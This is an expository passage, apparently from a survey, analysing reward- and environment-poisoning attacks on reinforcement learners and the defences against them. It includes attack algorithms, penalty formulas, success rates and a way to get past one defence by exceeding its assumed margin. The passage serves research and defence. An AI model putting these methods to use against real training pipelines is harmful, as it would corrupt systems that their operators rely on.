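A victim that uses a neural network has a much larger internal state, which includes every weight in the network and any stored experience. Zhang and colleagues tried their method on one such victim, a deep Q-network that had already learned to balance a pole on a cart. They froze all but the last layer of the network to keep the attacker's state manageable. The trained attacker ruined the victim's performance much faster than a simple attack that subtracted 1.1 from every reward.

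Sun and colleagues test four learners that adjust their policies directly, including the widely used PPO and A2C, on five standard control problems, from pole balancing to a simulated running animal. The learners train on one batch of experience at a time. The attacker can alter the states, actions or rewards by a limited amount in a limited number of batches. In most of the experiments, the attacker tries to make the learner perform badly.

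An attacker that can poison only some of the batches has to choose the right moments. For this purpose Sun and colleagues define the stability radius of an update, which is the smallest amount of poison that makes the resulting policy noticeably different:

φ_δ = inf { ε : some poisoning of size at most ε makes maxₛ d(π′(·|s), π̌′(·|s)) > δ }

Here δ is a threshold, no longer a change in reward. The victim would learn policy π′ from the clean batch and learns π̌′ from the poisoned one, and d measures the distance between their action probabilities in a state. If the radius is small, a small amount of poisoning is enough to divert the update. The radius is defined for a single update, so it depends on the algorithm, the victim's current policy and the batch that policy happened to produce.

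A proof limits how much reward the victim can lose to poison below the radius, but the limit is loose. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.1, it allows a loss of about 400 times the largest advantage, which is the most that any action's value differs from the policy's average in the same state. Determining whether a diverted policy is also a bad one therefore depends mostly on experiments.

The VA2C-P attack decides when to poison without computing the radius. It keeps a copy of the victim's policy and runs the victim's algorithm on it twice, once with the clean batch and once with a poisoned version. If the two results differ by more than they did in most earlier iterations, it sends the poisoned batch. To choose the poison, it trains its own network to estimate values from the true rewards, because the victim's estimates come from poisoned data and would mislead it.

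Sun and colleagues compared VA2C-P with a version that chose its moments at random, and careful timing did more damage in almost every case. Purely random poisoning often had little effect and in one case even helped the victim learn. Predicting the next update therefore seems to help the attacker, but VA2C-P predicts only one update ahead. To plan the whole campaign, the attacker would need to know what the victim will experience later. Even with that knowledge, choosing which few iterations to poison is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

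### What the less informed attacker loses

The white-box attacker copies the victim's weights before each update. The black-box attacker updates its own imitation of the victim by running the victim's algorithm on whatever batch the victim received, poisoned or clean. It relies on two learners with the same algorithm and data staying similar enough for an attack on one to work on the other. It doesn't train the imitation to reproduce the victim's actions.

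This attacker knows more than a "tapping" attacker is supposed to, because it also knows which algorithm the victim uses. It needs to know the algorithm to update the imitation.

Sun and colleagues report that black-box poisoning is "still effective, although worse than white-box poisoning". They compare the two in a single graph, averaging results over ten seeds, but don't say how much worse black-box poisoning is in any of the environments. Their results show that the attack can work without access to the learner's weights, but not whether that access helps more against PPO than against A2C, or more on a hard task than on an easy one.

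### Which missing knowledge causes the loss?

Neither comparison changes one unknown at a time.

| | Q-learner: non-adaptive against adaptive | Neural network: black-box against white-box |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | Same knowledge | Same knowledge |
| Initialisation | Same knowledge (a table of zeros) | Only the white-box attacker starts with the victim's weights |
| Current internal values | Only the adaptive attack uses them | One attacker reads them, the other estimates them |
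| Reacting to the victim's progress | Only the adaptive attack can | Both can |

The table suggests that the gap in the corridor has little to do with seeing inside the victim. Q-learning updates its Q-table by a fixed formula, so an attacker that knows the starting values, learning rate and discount factor, and watches every move and reward, can calculate the current Q-table without looking at it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the victim's Q-table always starts at zero, and its learning rate and discount factor are always 0.9. A black-box attacker that knew these values could carry out the fast adaptive attack exactly. The non-adaptive attacker is slow because its list of reward changes is fixed, so it can't teach the victim to go left and later teach it to go right.

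Not knowing the initialisation would make the calculation inexact, but the error fades. If e is the largest error anywhere in the attacker's version of the table, then an update leaves the entry it touches with an error of at most

(1 − α(1 − γ)) e

For the corridor victim this is 0.91e. For a victim with a learning rate of 0.1 and the same discount factor it is 0.99e, so a wrong guess about the starting table can mislead the attacker for much longer. These are worst cases, and errors next to the goal shrink faster because no later value adds error to them. Zhang's group did not test other starting tables, so their results do not show how much a wrong guess would harm the attack.

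For the neural networks, the most likely cause of the loss is the initialisation. If the black-box attacker's copy of the learner had started with the victim's weights, running the same algorithm on the same data would have kept the copy exact, apart from any randomness in the updates that the attacker can't see, such as the order in which the learner goes through its batch. But once training begins, an attacker who doesn't know the initial weights doesn't know the current ones either, and Sun and colleagues' comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. A test could separate them by giving one attacker only the initial weights, a second only the weights at the halfway point of training, and a third neither. If the third did nearly as well as the second, the initial mismatch would have faded by itself.

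Learners that reuse old experience add another unknown. Sun and colleagues also attacked one of these, SAC, assuming the attacker could alter the sample of stored experience the victim was about to learn from. They note that an attacker without this access could still alter or insert stored samples, but would not know which of them the victim will draw next.

The update rule is the only information that every attacker in both papers had, so these experiments don't show how much knowing it helps. Other attacks don't rely on it. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* presents one that starts without knowing the learner or the environment and provably comes close to the best white-box attack of its time. *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* assumes only that an efficient learner mostly takes optimal or near-optimal actions.

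## Attacks that rely only on a guarantee about the learner

An attacker doesn't need to know the learner's update rule if it changes the task itself. Victims A and B both switched to action 1 because the attacker had made it the better choice, and their tables affected only how long they took. An attacker with enough patience can therefore alter the rewards or the dynamics until the target policy is the best policy by a clear margin, keep the alteration in place, and wait, because any competent learner should find the target policy.

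### Making the target policy the best one

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, worked this out for an attacker that knows the environment but not the learner. They score a policy by ρ(π, M), its average reward per move over an endless run in environment M, with no discounting. The attacker looks for an altered environment M̂ in which

ρ(π†, M̂) ≥ ρ(π, M̂) + ε for every other policy π

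where π† is the target policy and ε is a margin above zero.

On a 4 × 4 grid with four actions, that is more than four billion conditions, one for each rival policy. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to check 48 of them, those for the target's "neighbours", the policies that differ from it in a single state. If the target policy is the best one, then from any rival you can switch some state to the target's action without lowering the score. Repeating this leads to the target, and the last policy before it is a neighbour, so the strongest rival is always a neighbour.

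For reward poisoning, the attacker solves this problem, in which R̄ stands for the original rewards:

minimise ‖R − R̄‖, subject to
- the margin condition for every neighbour
- R(s, π†(s)) = R̄(s, π†(s)) in every state s

The problem always has a solution. The attacker leaves the target actions alone and subtracts a penalty from the reward for every other action a in state s:

χ(s, a) = max { 0, (ρ(neighbour) − ρ(π†) + ε) / μ(s) }

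The neighbour here is the policy that takes a in s, and μ(s) is the share of time it spends in s. Suppose its average reward is 0.05 higher per move than the target policy's, and it spends a quarter of its time in s. With a margin of 0.1, the penalty is (0.05 + 0.1)/0.25 = 0.6. If it spent only 1% of its time in s, the penalty would have to be 15, because it would apply so rarely.

Under the second condition, the attacker no longer has to change anything once the victim behaves as the attacker wants. Without that condition, the attacker can often make smaller changes, but must keep making them for as long as the victim trains. In experiments by Rakhsha and colleagues, the total amount of change grew in proportion to time when the attack also altered the target actions. When it did not, the average change per move shrank towards zero.

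Environment poisoning similarly makes unwanted actions lead more often to the state from which the target policy has the worst prospects. This can fail. For example, if every action in every state gives the same reward, all policies score the same whatever the dynamics. In a four-state test environment, reward poisoning achieved every margin up to 1, but no change to the dynamics could achieve a margin above 0.85.

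### Why a competent learner ends up there

The guarantee concerns regret, which is the reward a learner has missed by not following the best policy from the start:

Regret(T) = ρ* T − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

Here ρ* is the best policy's average reward and T is the number of moves. A learner is no-regret if its expected regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average loss per move shrinks towards zero. Several algorithms for small environments have been proven to be no-regret. One is UCRL, which keeps a range of plausible environments and acts as if the most favourable were the real one.

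In the poisoned environment the best policy is the target policy, so a departure from the target is a mistake by the learner's own standard. The margin condition means that each departure costs at least ε/μ_max in the long run, where μ_max is the largest value of μ(s) for any neighbour. Added up, these costs equal the regret, apart from a correction for where the run starts and ends. The correction is at most 2‖V‖, where V(s) measures how much better or worse than average it is to be in state s. Dividing the total by the cost of one departure gives the result:

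expected departures ≤ (μ_max / ε) × (expected Regret(T) + 2‖V‖)

If regret grows like √T, the share of moves that depart from the target shrinks like 1/√T. The attacker's total penalty is at most the largest single penalty times the number of departures, so the average penalty per move shrinks too.

The victim's initialisation, current internal values and exploration do not appear in the bound, because the regret guarantee already covers them. This attacker needs to know only one of the six unknowns listed earlier, the environment.

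The attack needs this guarantee to work. Suppose a victim never explores and starts with value estimates of −100 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. If the attacker makes action 2 pay −1, its estimate falls towards −1 but stays far above −100, so the victim never tries action 1, which pays 0, and the attack fails. A no-regret learner cannot keep choosing action 2 like this, because its regret would grow by 1 with every move.

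Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attack on a UCRL learner in the four-state environment, where the target policy was always to move right. Over 20 runs, the learner came to follow the target policy, though the attack did not use the learner's algorithm.

### U2, an attack that has to learn the environment first

The attack above requires the attacker to know the transitions and rewards. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* removes this requirement with an attack called U2, which applies to a sequence of L learners that train in the same environment for T moves each. The attacker uses the early learners to gather data for attacking the rest.

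The learners may use different algorithms, but each makes T moves and must meet two conditions. The number of clearly suboptimal actions it takes must grow more slowly than T. It must also be very likely to find a nearly optimal policy within those T moves. The attacker does not know how quickly or how reliably any learner does this.

**Forcing exploration.** The attacker replaces every reward with the toss of a fair coin, 0 or 1, whatever the learner does. A competent learner has to rule out that some action has a slightly higher average reward than the others, and it can do that only by trying them all. The proof uses two other environments, one in which a particular action's average reward is slightly higher than a fair coin's and one in which it is slightly lower. A learner that had hardly tried the action could not tell these environments apart and would probably choose badly in one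 of them, violating its guarantee. Better learners therefore explore more for the attacker. If a learner can halve its distance from the best policy, the guaranteed number of visits quadruples.

**Estimating the environment.** The victim sees only coin tosses, but the attacker also sees the true rewards and the transitions. It averages them for each state-action pair and computes a confidence interval around each average. The intervals shrink with the square root of the number of observations. Together they define a set of plausible environments that very probably contains the real one.

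**Deciding when to stop.** After each learner, the attacker checks how much its uncertainty would add to the penalties. It stops exploring once every penalty is guaranteed to be at most a chosen amount m above the one a fully informed attacker would use.

**Attacking.** From then on, the attacker leaves target actions alone and penalises every other action by enough to keep the margin in all the plausible environments:

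penalty(s, a) = max { 0, Q_high(s, a) − V_low(s) + ε / μ_low(s) }

Q_high is the highest plausible value of the action, V_low is the lowest plausible value of the target policy from that state, and μ_low is the lowest plausible share of time that the neighbour spends there. The attacker is therefore planning for the worst case over environments rather than over victims.

The attacker's cost counts every change to a reward, plus a charge λ whenever a learner departs from the target. With high probability, the average cost per move is at most

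(k₀ / L) × (cost of a poisoned exploration move) + (Δ* + λ + m) × (suboptimal moves / T)

where k₀ bounds the number of learners used up in exploration and Δ* is the informed attacker's largest penalty. The informed attacker's bound is (Δ* + λ) × (suboptimal moves / T). Since k₀ grows only with the logarithm of L, the first term vanishes when there are enough learners, and the remaining difference is m, which the attacker chooses.

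U2's stopping rule can require a very large number of observations. On the 4 × 4 grid with four actions, it requires more than 22 million observations of every state-action pair, even with m equal to the whole range of rewards. This figure assumes rewards that span a range of 1 with noise of about the same size, a discount factor of 0.9, 1,000 learners and an error parameter of 5%. At a discount factor of 0.99, the rule requires over 10,000 times as many observations. The intervals behind the rule are conservative, so an attacker could probably stop much sooner, but it would lose the guarantee.

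The conditions on the learners are also strict. On this grid, each learner must have a more than 99.8% chance of coming within 0.022 of the best return, even though the coin tosses alone are worth up to 5 on average. The theorem further assumes that every policy visits every state.

U2 is of little use against a single victim because its exploration phase would use up that victim. An attacker that has watched many unpoisoned learners in the same environment can skip exploration and start with the penalties.

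### Deep learners, where the guarantee becomes an assumption

Nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for the standard algorithms that train neural networks in large environments, so the attacks on these learners assume one. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assumes that an efficient learner in any unchanging environment will very probably find a nearly optimal policy and mostly take nearly optimal actions. Its attacker knows neither the algorithm nor the environment.

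In the "action evasion" version of this destructive attack, the attacker draws one action at random for each state and penalises the victim for taking that action or one close to it. The victim learns to avoid these actions, and if any of them was essential, such as the only correct turn in a maze, its policy fails. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a SAC learner scores about 3,500 without an attack. Its best policy averaged 3,335 when the attacker could poison 0.5% of training steps, 2,220 at 1%, and 55 at 2%. The attack failed in some other cases, including a deep Q-network learning to land a simulated spacecraft. The paper suggests that the assumption about the learner may not have held there.

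Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea to a target policy. Their attacker subtracts a penalty in proportion to how far the victim's action is from the target action:

r′ = r − Δ · d(a, π†(s))

The distance d lies between 0 and 1. For discrete actions, it is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. The attacker needs only a copy of the target policy and a value for Δ. If Δ is too small, the target policy is not the best one and the attack has almost no effect. Setting Δ too high is a less serious mistake, because the attacker changes rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy. A rough, high guess can therefore replace U2's long exploration, although without its guarantee.

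The table shows the distance between the victim's actions and the target's, averaged over all of training and over ten runs. A "random" target is an arbitrary policy, and a "medium" one comes from a half-trained agent.

| Task and victim | Target | Distance without attack | Distance under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm), double dueling DQN | Random | 0.68 | 0.02 |
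| Hopper, DDPG | Random | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Hopper, DDPG | Medium | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged robot), SAC | Random | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged robot), SAC | Medium | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The Acrobot learner took the target action on 98% of its moves. The Walker2d learner with the medium target was on average a third of the maximum distance from its target, with a mean penalty of 9.9 per move. An attacker could not rely on that learner adopting the target policy within the training run.

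These numbers are the main support for the argument, because the theory behind them is close to circular. In effect, Xu and Singh assume that the victim will learn what the attack rewards. They assume that efficient learners find the best actions in a certain set of environments, and that the poisoned environment always belongs to this set.

*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) considers only small environments, but its attacker learns how to poison while the victim trains. The attacker chooses a table of values in which each target action's value exceeds those of the other actions by a fixed gap, then computes rewards that would produce this table. It updates the table and the rewards by gradient descent after each batch of the victim's experience. It can also replace the victim's next state with another state the victim could have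 reached.

In a maze, a Q-learning victim learned to take a route through penalised cells. At the junction where the two routes split, the target action's lead averaged 1.0 over five runs, exactly the gap the attacker had set. However, the experiment avoids the hardest part of the problem. Every round supplies a fresh sample for every state-action pair, so neither the victim nor the attacker has to explore, and the attacker knows from the start which states can follow which. The paper also leaves open whether the method always converges. Until it does, the victim's environment keeps changing, so an ordinary regret guarantee does not apply.

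### Which tasks resist

Many learners describe each state-action pair by a list of features and generalise between pairs with similar features, whereas a tabular learner treats each pair separately. This generalisation can make some target policies impossible to teach without extensive poisoning.

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, found an exact test for linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of the features. Each pair of state and action has a feature list φ(s, a), and its reward is φ(s, a) · θ for some list of weights θ. The attacker looks for new weights θ† that give the largest lead ε:

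maximise ε, subject to
- Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every other action a
- φ(s, π†(s)) · θ† = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ
- a limit on the size of θ†

The first two constraints apply in every state that the target policy visits, and Q is the value of an action under the new weights. As in the 2020 attack, the target policy must lead by a margin while the rewards for its own actions stay unchanged. Let ε\* be the largest achievable margin. An attacker whose total tampering grows more slowly than the number of episodes can make any no-regret learner follow the target in nearly every episode if and only if ε\* is above zero. When ε\* is below zero, the proof shows that LSVI-UCB, a standard no-regret learner with no special defences, resists every attack with tampering limited in this way.

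For example, a task with a single state and three actions resists attack if the actions have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) and the third action is the target. Whatever the weights are, the third action's reward is the average of the other two, so its lead over the better of them is at most 0. A learner with a separate table entry for each action would not have this protection.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the test on three simulated control tasks. A neural network learned a set of features for each task, and its training is partly random, so the test could mark the same task as vulnerable in one trial and resistant in another. They collected 100 vulnerable and 100 resistant cases per task. By two measures, attacks succeeded in 97–100% of the vulnerable cases and failed in 88–95% of the resistant ones. A defender could run the test on several sets of features and keep one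 that it marks as resistant. But the test covers only one target policy at a time, so the defender would have to guess which policies an attacker might want.

The same paper has an attack for an unknown environment that, unlike U2, needs only one learner. The attacker spends roughly the first √T of T episodes steering the victim towards the target and gathering data, then switches to fixed penalties. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the victim follows the target in all but about T^(3/4) episodes, which is about 32,000 in a million. The theorem assumes a UCRL-type learner, so it covers fewer victims than U2 does. It also depends on several other conditions, including that the early phase succeeds.

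### Where the guarantee stops helping the attacker

A regret bound describes a learner's behavior over long runs. Suppose a learner's regret is at most 20√T, μ_max is ½, the margin is 0.1, and the correction for start and end is small enough to ignore. Then there are at most 100√T departures.

| Moves | Most departures the bound allows | Share of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
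| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |

The bound gives no guarantee for the first 10,000 moves. The attacks by Bector's group in the 3D grid world end within about 1,200 episodes. An attacker with so little time needs to know how this particular victim learns, and a long-run guarantee doesn't provide that information.

A bound on the total number of departures also doesn't limit where they happen, so it is of little use to an attacker who cares about a rare situation. In the five-cell corridor of the last section, a victim that has learned to move right in the other cells reaches the leftmost one about once in 8,000 moves. Not counting exploratory moves, it could choose the wrong action in that cell forever and still follow the target 99.99% of the time. Its attack accuracy, which counts states rather than moves, would be only 80%.

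Most of the Q-learning victims in this literature are not strictly no-regret learners. A victim that takes a random action one time in ten, with four actions to choose from, departs from any target policy on at least 7.5% of its moves throughout training. It can still learn to rate the target policy's actions highest, but the attacker's average cost never falls to zero.

Deep learners can fail to find the best policy, as the TD3 attackers that Zhang's group trained from scratch did. This failure gives a defender little protection, because a learner that misses the best policy in a poisoned task may well miss it in the original task too. It is useful to a defender when the learner does well at its own task but poorly at the attacker's, as with the three actions above.

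### Does it help to keep the learner secret?

Hiding the learner's algorithm does not stop a margin-based attack on a no-regret learner. U2 needs more poisoning than the informed attack, but only because it does not know the environment, since the informed attack ignores the algorithm too. The comparison therefore does not measure the benefit of knowing the algorithm. The attacks on a visible Q-table showed that this knowledge can make an attack much faster, so hiding the algorithm may delay an attack long enough to matter in a short training run.

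*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) is one of the few papers to compare secrecy with a change to the learner. Its victims choose among five options with noisy rewards, 500 times in a row, while an attacker alters 40% of the rewards. The attacker tries to make the victim earn less rather than follow a particular policy, so the results are only indirect evidence about targeted attacks.

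Sasnauskas and colleagues trained an attacker against each of three victims and then tested it on the others. The first victim, Thompson sampling, is an algorithm that picks each option with the probability it assigns to that option being the best. The second, DPT, is a neural network that learns a new task from its history of actions and rewards, without changing its weights. The third, AT-DPT, is the same network after extra training against a population of attackers. The table shows how much true reward each victim lost compared with always choosing the best option, averaged over ten repeats.

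| Victim | Attacker trained on Thompson sampling | Attacker trained on DPT | Attacker trained on AT-DPT | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 97.7 | 106.3 | 8.7 |
| DPT | 62.0 | 59.4 | 63.6 | 11.5 |
| AT-DPT | 29.8 | 24.8 | 24.2 | 13.0 |

Thompson sampling lost at least as much to attackers trained against a different algorithm as to those trained against it, so hiding the algorithm would not have protected it. Changing how the learner treats rewards did reduce the damage. AT-DPT lost less than a third as much as Thompson sampling under every attacker, though it did slightly worse when there was no attack.

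That protection depends on which attackers AT-DPT was trained against. The attackers in the table apply a fixed change to each option. When Sasnauskas and colleagues trained an attacker that could respond to the victim's past choices, AT-DPT's loss rose to 88.1. A version trained against this kind of attacker kept the loss to 37.1, but lost 21.3 with no attack.

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, take a different route. Their learner does not try to earn the most from the rewards it sees, so it escapes the no-regret argument on purpose. It receives a complete table of possibly poisoned rewards and asks which true rewards an attacker could have started from. An attacker that changes as little as possible pushes rival policies down only as far as it must, so the ones it had to push down end up exactly ε below the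 target. When the learner finds neighbours at exactly that distance, it considers that their true rewards may have been higher. It then picks the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over π: the lowest true score of π over all rewards R that the attack would have turned into the observed ones

Under this policy, the learner's true score is at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards. In a four-state example the target policy's true score is −0.42, the defended learner gets 0.03, and the best possible score is 0.34. (The caption to this example seems to swap the target policy's true and poisoned scores.)

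The learner does not know the attacker's margin, so it has to assume an upper limit for it. Banihashem and colleagues prove that if the real margin is above this limit, the defence returns exactly the target policy. In the example the margin is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2, so an attacker that knew the limit could choose a margin of 0.21 and make the defence return the target policy. This would raise the attacker's penalty from 0.6 to 1.04 in the calculation near the start of this section. The learner cannot avoid the problem by assuming a very high limit, because it might then abandon a policy that really is the best when nobody has attacked. With this defence, the learner therefore has more reason to hide the limit than to hide its learning algorithm.

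An attacker like U2 might get past the defence without knowing the limit. Because U2 is unsure of the environment, it adds a safety allowance to its penalties, and this allowance differs from action to action. The target's rivals would therefore end up at various distances below it instead of exactly ε, and the learner would recognise few of them. An experiment by Banihashem and colleagues is consistent with this. Random noise added to the rewards after an attack weakened the defence more than noise added before it, because the learner could no longer identify all the rivals that the attack had lowered.

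## Training the attack on stand-in victims

An attack that has to finish within about a thousand episodes can't rely on a long-run guarantee, but the attacker can practise first on a learner it sets up itself, called a proxy victim. It attacks the proxy, resets it and tries again until it has a strategy that works, then uses that strategy on the real victim.

The attacker can't write down the transition function F, which describes how the victim responds to each change, so it practices on a proxy. It makes a change, lets the proxy train, and observes the response. This requires the victim's environment, or a good copy that the attacker can run.

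But these responses come from the proxy's F, and the strategy will later meet the victim's. Suppose the two learners start out identical inside, and that after any change their possible responses differ by a total variation distance of at most δ. This means that one could pair up their random choices so that they respond identically with a probability of at least 1 − δ. They then stay identical through n attack steps with a probability of at least (1 − δ)ⁿ, so

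success rate on the victim ≥ success rate on the proxy − [1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ]

If a strategy always works on the proxy within 15 attack steps, it works on the victim at least 86% of the time when δ is 1% and at least 46% of the time when δ is 5%. The real rate can be much higher, because an attacker that watches the victim can correct for an unexpected response at the next step.

### TEPA, an attack that practises on one proxy

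In 2021, Xu and colleagues used a proxy in their transferable environment-poisoning attack, TEPA. The attacker changes the heights in the 3D grid world and minimises the discounted sum of its costs over all attack steps, where the cost of one step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence rate from the first section. Written out in full, this cost is a sum of two averages, one for the altered environment and one for the victim's policy:

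cᵢ = Σₛ,ₐ qᵢ(s) πᵢ(a | s) KL(Tᵢ ‖ T₀) + Σₛ qᵢ(s) KL(πᵢ ‖ π†)

Here qᵢ(s) is the share of time the victim spends in state s, and KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p log(p / p′). In states the attacker doesn't target, π† is the victim's own policy, so these states add nothing to the second average.

In the earlier example of a raised cell, the chance of stepping onto it drops from 95% to 25%, which gives a divergence of 1.70 for that move. While the victim still spends a tenth of its moves trying the step, the penalty for the change is 0.17 per attack step. Once the victim has learned to go round and tries the step only once in a thousand moves, the penalty falls to 0.0017. An effective barrier therefore incurs almost no penalty, even though the terrain is as altered as before.

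As written, the formula fails in the targeted states. The target policy gives every unwanted action a probability of 0, so if the victim ever takes one, the formula divides by zero and the cost becomes infinite. A working version has to give the unwanted actions a small probability.

The practice goes as follows:

1. The attacker restores the original terrain and the proxy's initial policy.
2. A neural network receives the proxy's policy and the terrain, and returns a change to the height of each cell.
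3. The proxy trains on the new terrain for a fixed number of moves.
4. The attacker calculates the cost, stores the whole step, and uses its stored steps to improve the network.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the proxy prefers the desired action in every targeted state or the attacker reaches its limit of attack steps. Then the next round begins at step 1.

The proxy starts every round from the same initial policy, so practice runs differ only because of the attacker's changes and randomness in training.

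When the proxy and the victim used the same algorithm, TEPA reached an attack accuracy of 95%. The reward-poisoning attack by Zhang's group reached 85% with its fast adaptive method and 40% without it. The two attacks give the attacker different powers, so these figures don't show that poisoning the environment generally works better than poisoning rewards.

### Does the strategy work on other algorithms?

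Xu and colleagues expect it to, because the environment determines which policy is best, while the algorithm only affects how efficiently the learner finds it. Attacks with a margin rely on the same reasoning, which is sound if the altered environment stays in place long enough. But TEPA doesn't enforce a margin, and practice stops as soon as the proxy prefers the target actions, so the final terrain could in principle suit only a learner with the proxy's history. This did not happen in the example shown in Xu's thesis, where the target path ran downhill and the other routes were rugged, so the target path had become optimal.

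To test the idea, Xu and colleagues trained one strategy on each of three proxies and tried all three strategies on victims with other algorithms. The three algorithms correct a table entry towards different estimates of an action's value:

| Learner | New estimate |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | The reward, plus the discounted value of the best next action |
| Sarsa | The reward, plus the discounted value of the next action it actually takes |
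| Monte Carlo | The discounted sum of all rewards from there to the end of the episode |

Every strategy met the group's threshold for a successful transfer, an accuracy above 80% within 3,000 of the victim's moves. In this test the attacker did not know the victim's algorithm but could see its policy. The strategy trained on the Q-learning proxy did slightly better than the one trained on the Sarsa proxy and much better than the one trained on the Monte Carlo proxy. In the reworked experiments in Xu's thesis, every pairing of proxy and victim reached at least 90% within 500 episodes, and attacks were faster when the two shared an algorithm.

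Xu and colleagues suggest that the Q-learning proxy makes a better teacher because it explores more. That seems doubtful, since they list the same exploration rate of one random action in ten for all three algorithms. Another possible reason is that the algorithms take in a change to the environment at different speeds. Suppose a route has five moves, the attacker makes the last one cost 10 points more, and the victim keeps following the route. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, the entry for the first move falls by these amounts:

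| Episodes since the change | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 0.4 |
| 80 | 10.0 | 9.1 |

Monte Carlo learning includes the extra penalty in its value estimates after the first complete episode. In Q-learning, the effect of the penalty spreads back by at most one cell per episode, and each update passes on only a tenth of it. Sarsa would behave exactly like Q-learning here. An attack strategy trained on a Monte Carlo proxy could therefore be wrong about when a Q-learner will change its behaviour.

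The difference nearly disappears after 80 episodes, so a strategy should carry over better if the attacker lets the victim train longer between changes. The example leaves out the noise in long, slippery episodes, which affects Monte Carlo most. In the thesis, Monte Carlo victims were slower to adopt the target policy, needing up to 10,000 moves when the proxy used the same algorithm, compared with 4,000 for the others.

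In the 2021 experiments, by contrast, all three kinds of victim reached about 100% within 2,000 moves. Details of the set-up can evidently matter as much as the victim's algorithm. One detail that changed was the attacker's own learning algorithm, from TD3 to the related DDPG.

### Three proxies instead of one

An attacker that doesn't know the victim's algorithm also doesn't know which proxy to choose. Xu trained a strategy on a Q-learning, a Sarsa and a Monte Carlo proxy together, with this cost:

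C = Σₙ cₙ − βH

The first term adds up the cost for each proxy. H is the entropy of a distribution built from the proxies' distances to the target policy, and it is largest when those distances are equal. So the weight β sets how strongly the attacker tries to move the proxies at the same pace. Xu does this for stealth, because a victim that behaves very differently from the rest might reveal the attack.

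Xu then attacked 15 victims, five of each kind, in 50 repeated runs. The strategy converted the whole population within three attack steps. It outperformed the strategies trained on Sarsa or Monte Carlo alone, but was only about as fast as the one trained on Q-learning alone. Its results varied less from victim to victim, especially after the first attack step.

Practising on several algorithms thus protected the attacker from choosing a bad proxy, but it was no faster than practising on the best one. The lower variation may come from the variety of proxies or from the entropy term, which rewards low variation. A test with β at zero would separate the two. All the victims used algorithms that the strategy had practised on, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work against a fourth.

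Each of the 15 victims had its own environment, and the attacker chose a separate change for each, which amounts to attacking 15 single victims in parallel.

### Practising on whole training runs

TEPA can adjust to the victim at every attack step, but the attacker in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) commits to a plan before the victim starts learning. This attacker can't see the victim's actions or parameters, and it can't change the rewards or dynamics. It can only add a message to what the victim observes, like the picture on a billboard beside a road where a self-driving car is learning. The message is a fixed function of the environment's state throughout the victim's training.

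To find a good function, the attacker has to know how an entire training run turns out. Lu and colleagues use evolution strategies, a method of improvement by trial and error. The attacker makes N random variations φ + σεₙ of its parameters φ, trains a new victim from scratch under each, and moves φ in the direction

(1 / Nσ) Σₙ Jₙ εₙ

where Jₙ is the attacker's score for run n. In the destructive version, the score is minus the victim's average reward over all of its training. Variations with high scores pull φ towards themselves, and the attacker never needs a formula for how the victim learns. The price is the number of victims. For a pole-balancing task, Lu and colleagues trained about 8.4 million, which took two hours on four graphics processors.

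Each of these victims started with fresh random weights, but all used PPO, with the same network size, learning rate and other settings within each task. Lu and colleagues then tested a single trained attacker on ten victims with different seeds, which learned much worse than victims that received blank or random messages. The attack therefore carried over to new initialisations and new exploration under the same algorithm and settings.

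The study also compares this method with an attacker that keeps learning while the victim does. That attacker could send random messages, change them during training and practise on the victim itself, yet it did less harm in the end because the victim learned to ignore it. Lu and colleagues say this happened because the attacker did not account for how the victim's policy would develop in the long run. But the two attackers also used different optimisation methods, so the comparison doesn't show that planning over whole runs caused the difference.

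In another version, the attacker sends messages during training so that other messages can control the victim afterwards. The attacker gets one attempt at a finished victim it has never practised on, and the attack scored close to an agent trained directly for the attacker's goal. This seems to be partly because the training messages made the victims more alike. In a pendulum task, ten victims trained under the learned messages reacted to later messages in almost the same way, while ten trained under random messages varied much more. An attacker can therefore reduce its uncertainty about the victim by choosing an attack that makes different victims respond alike, as well as by learning more about them.

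Lu and colleagues prove that the attack has no effect on any tabular learner whose initial policy is the same for every message. The message only decides which row of the table the learner uses for each state, and the rows don't influence each other. Neural networks are vulnerable because an update for one observation also changes the response to others. A strategy that works on millions of neural-network proxies can therefore have no effect on a Q-table in the same environment.

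### One change for a whole group

*Poisoning the Well* (Bector, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker that has to influence several learners with the same change. The attacker alters either one terrain that all the learners share or a blueprint from which each learner receives a copy.

This differs from attacking one victim of an unknown type. Against a single victim that was equally likely to be A, which switches after one poisoned step, or B, which needs 16, a watchful attacker needed 8.5 steps on average. Now suppose that it faces K victims, each equally likely to be A or B, and must poison all of them until the last one has switched. The expected number of steps is

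16 − 15 / 2ᴷ

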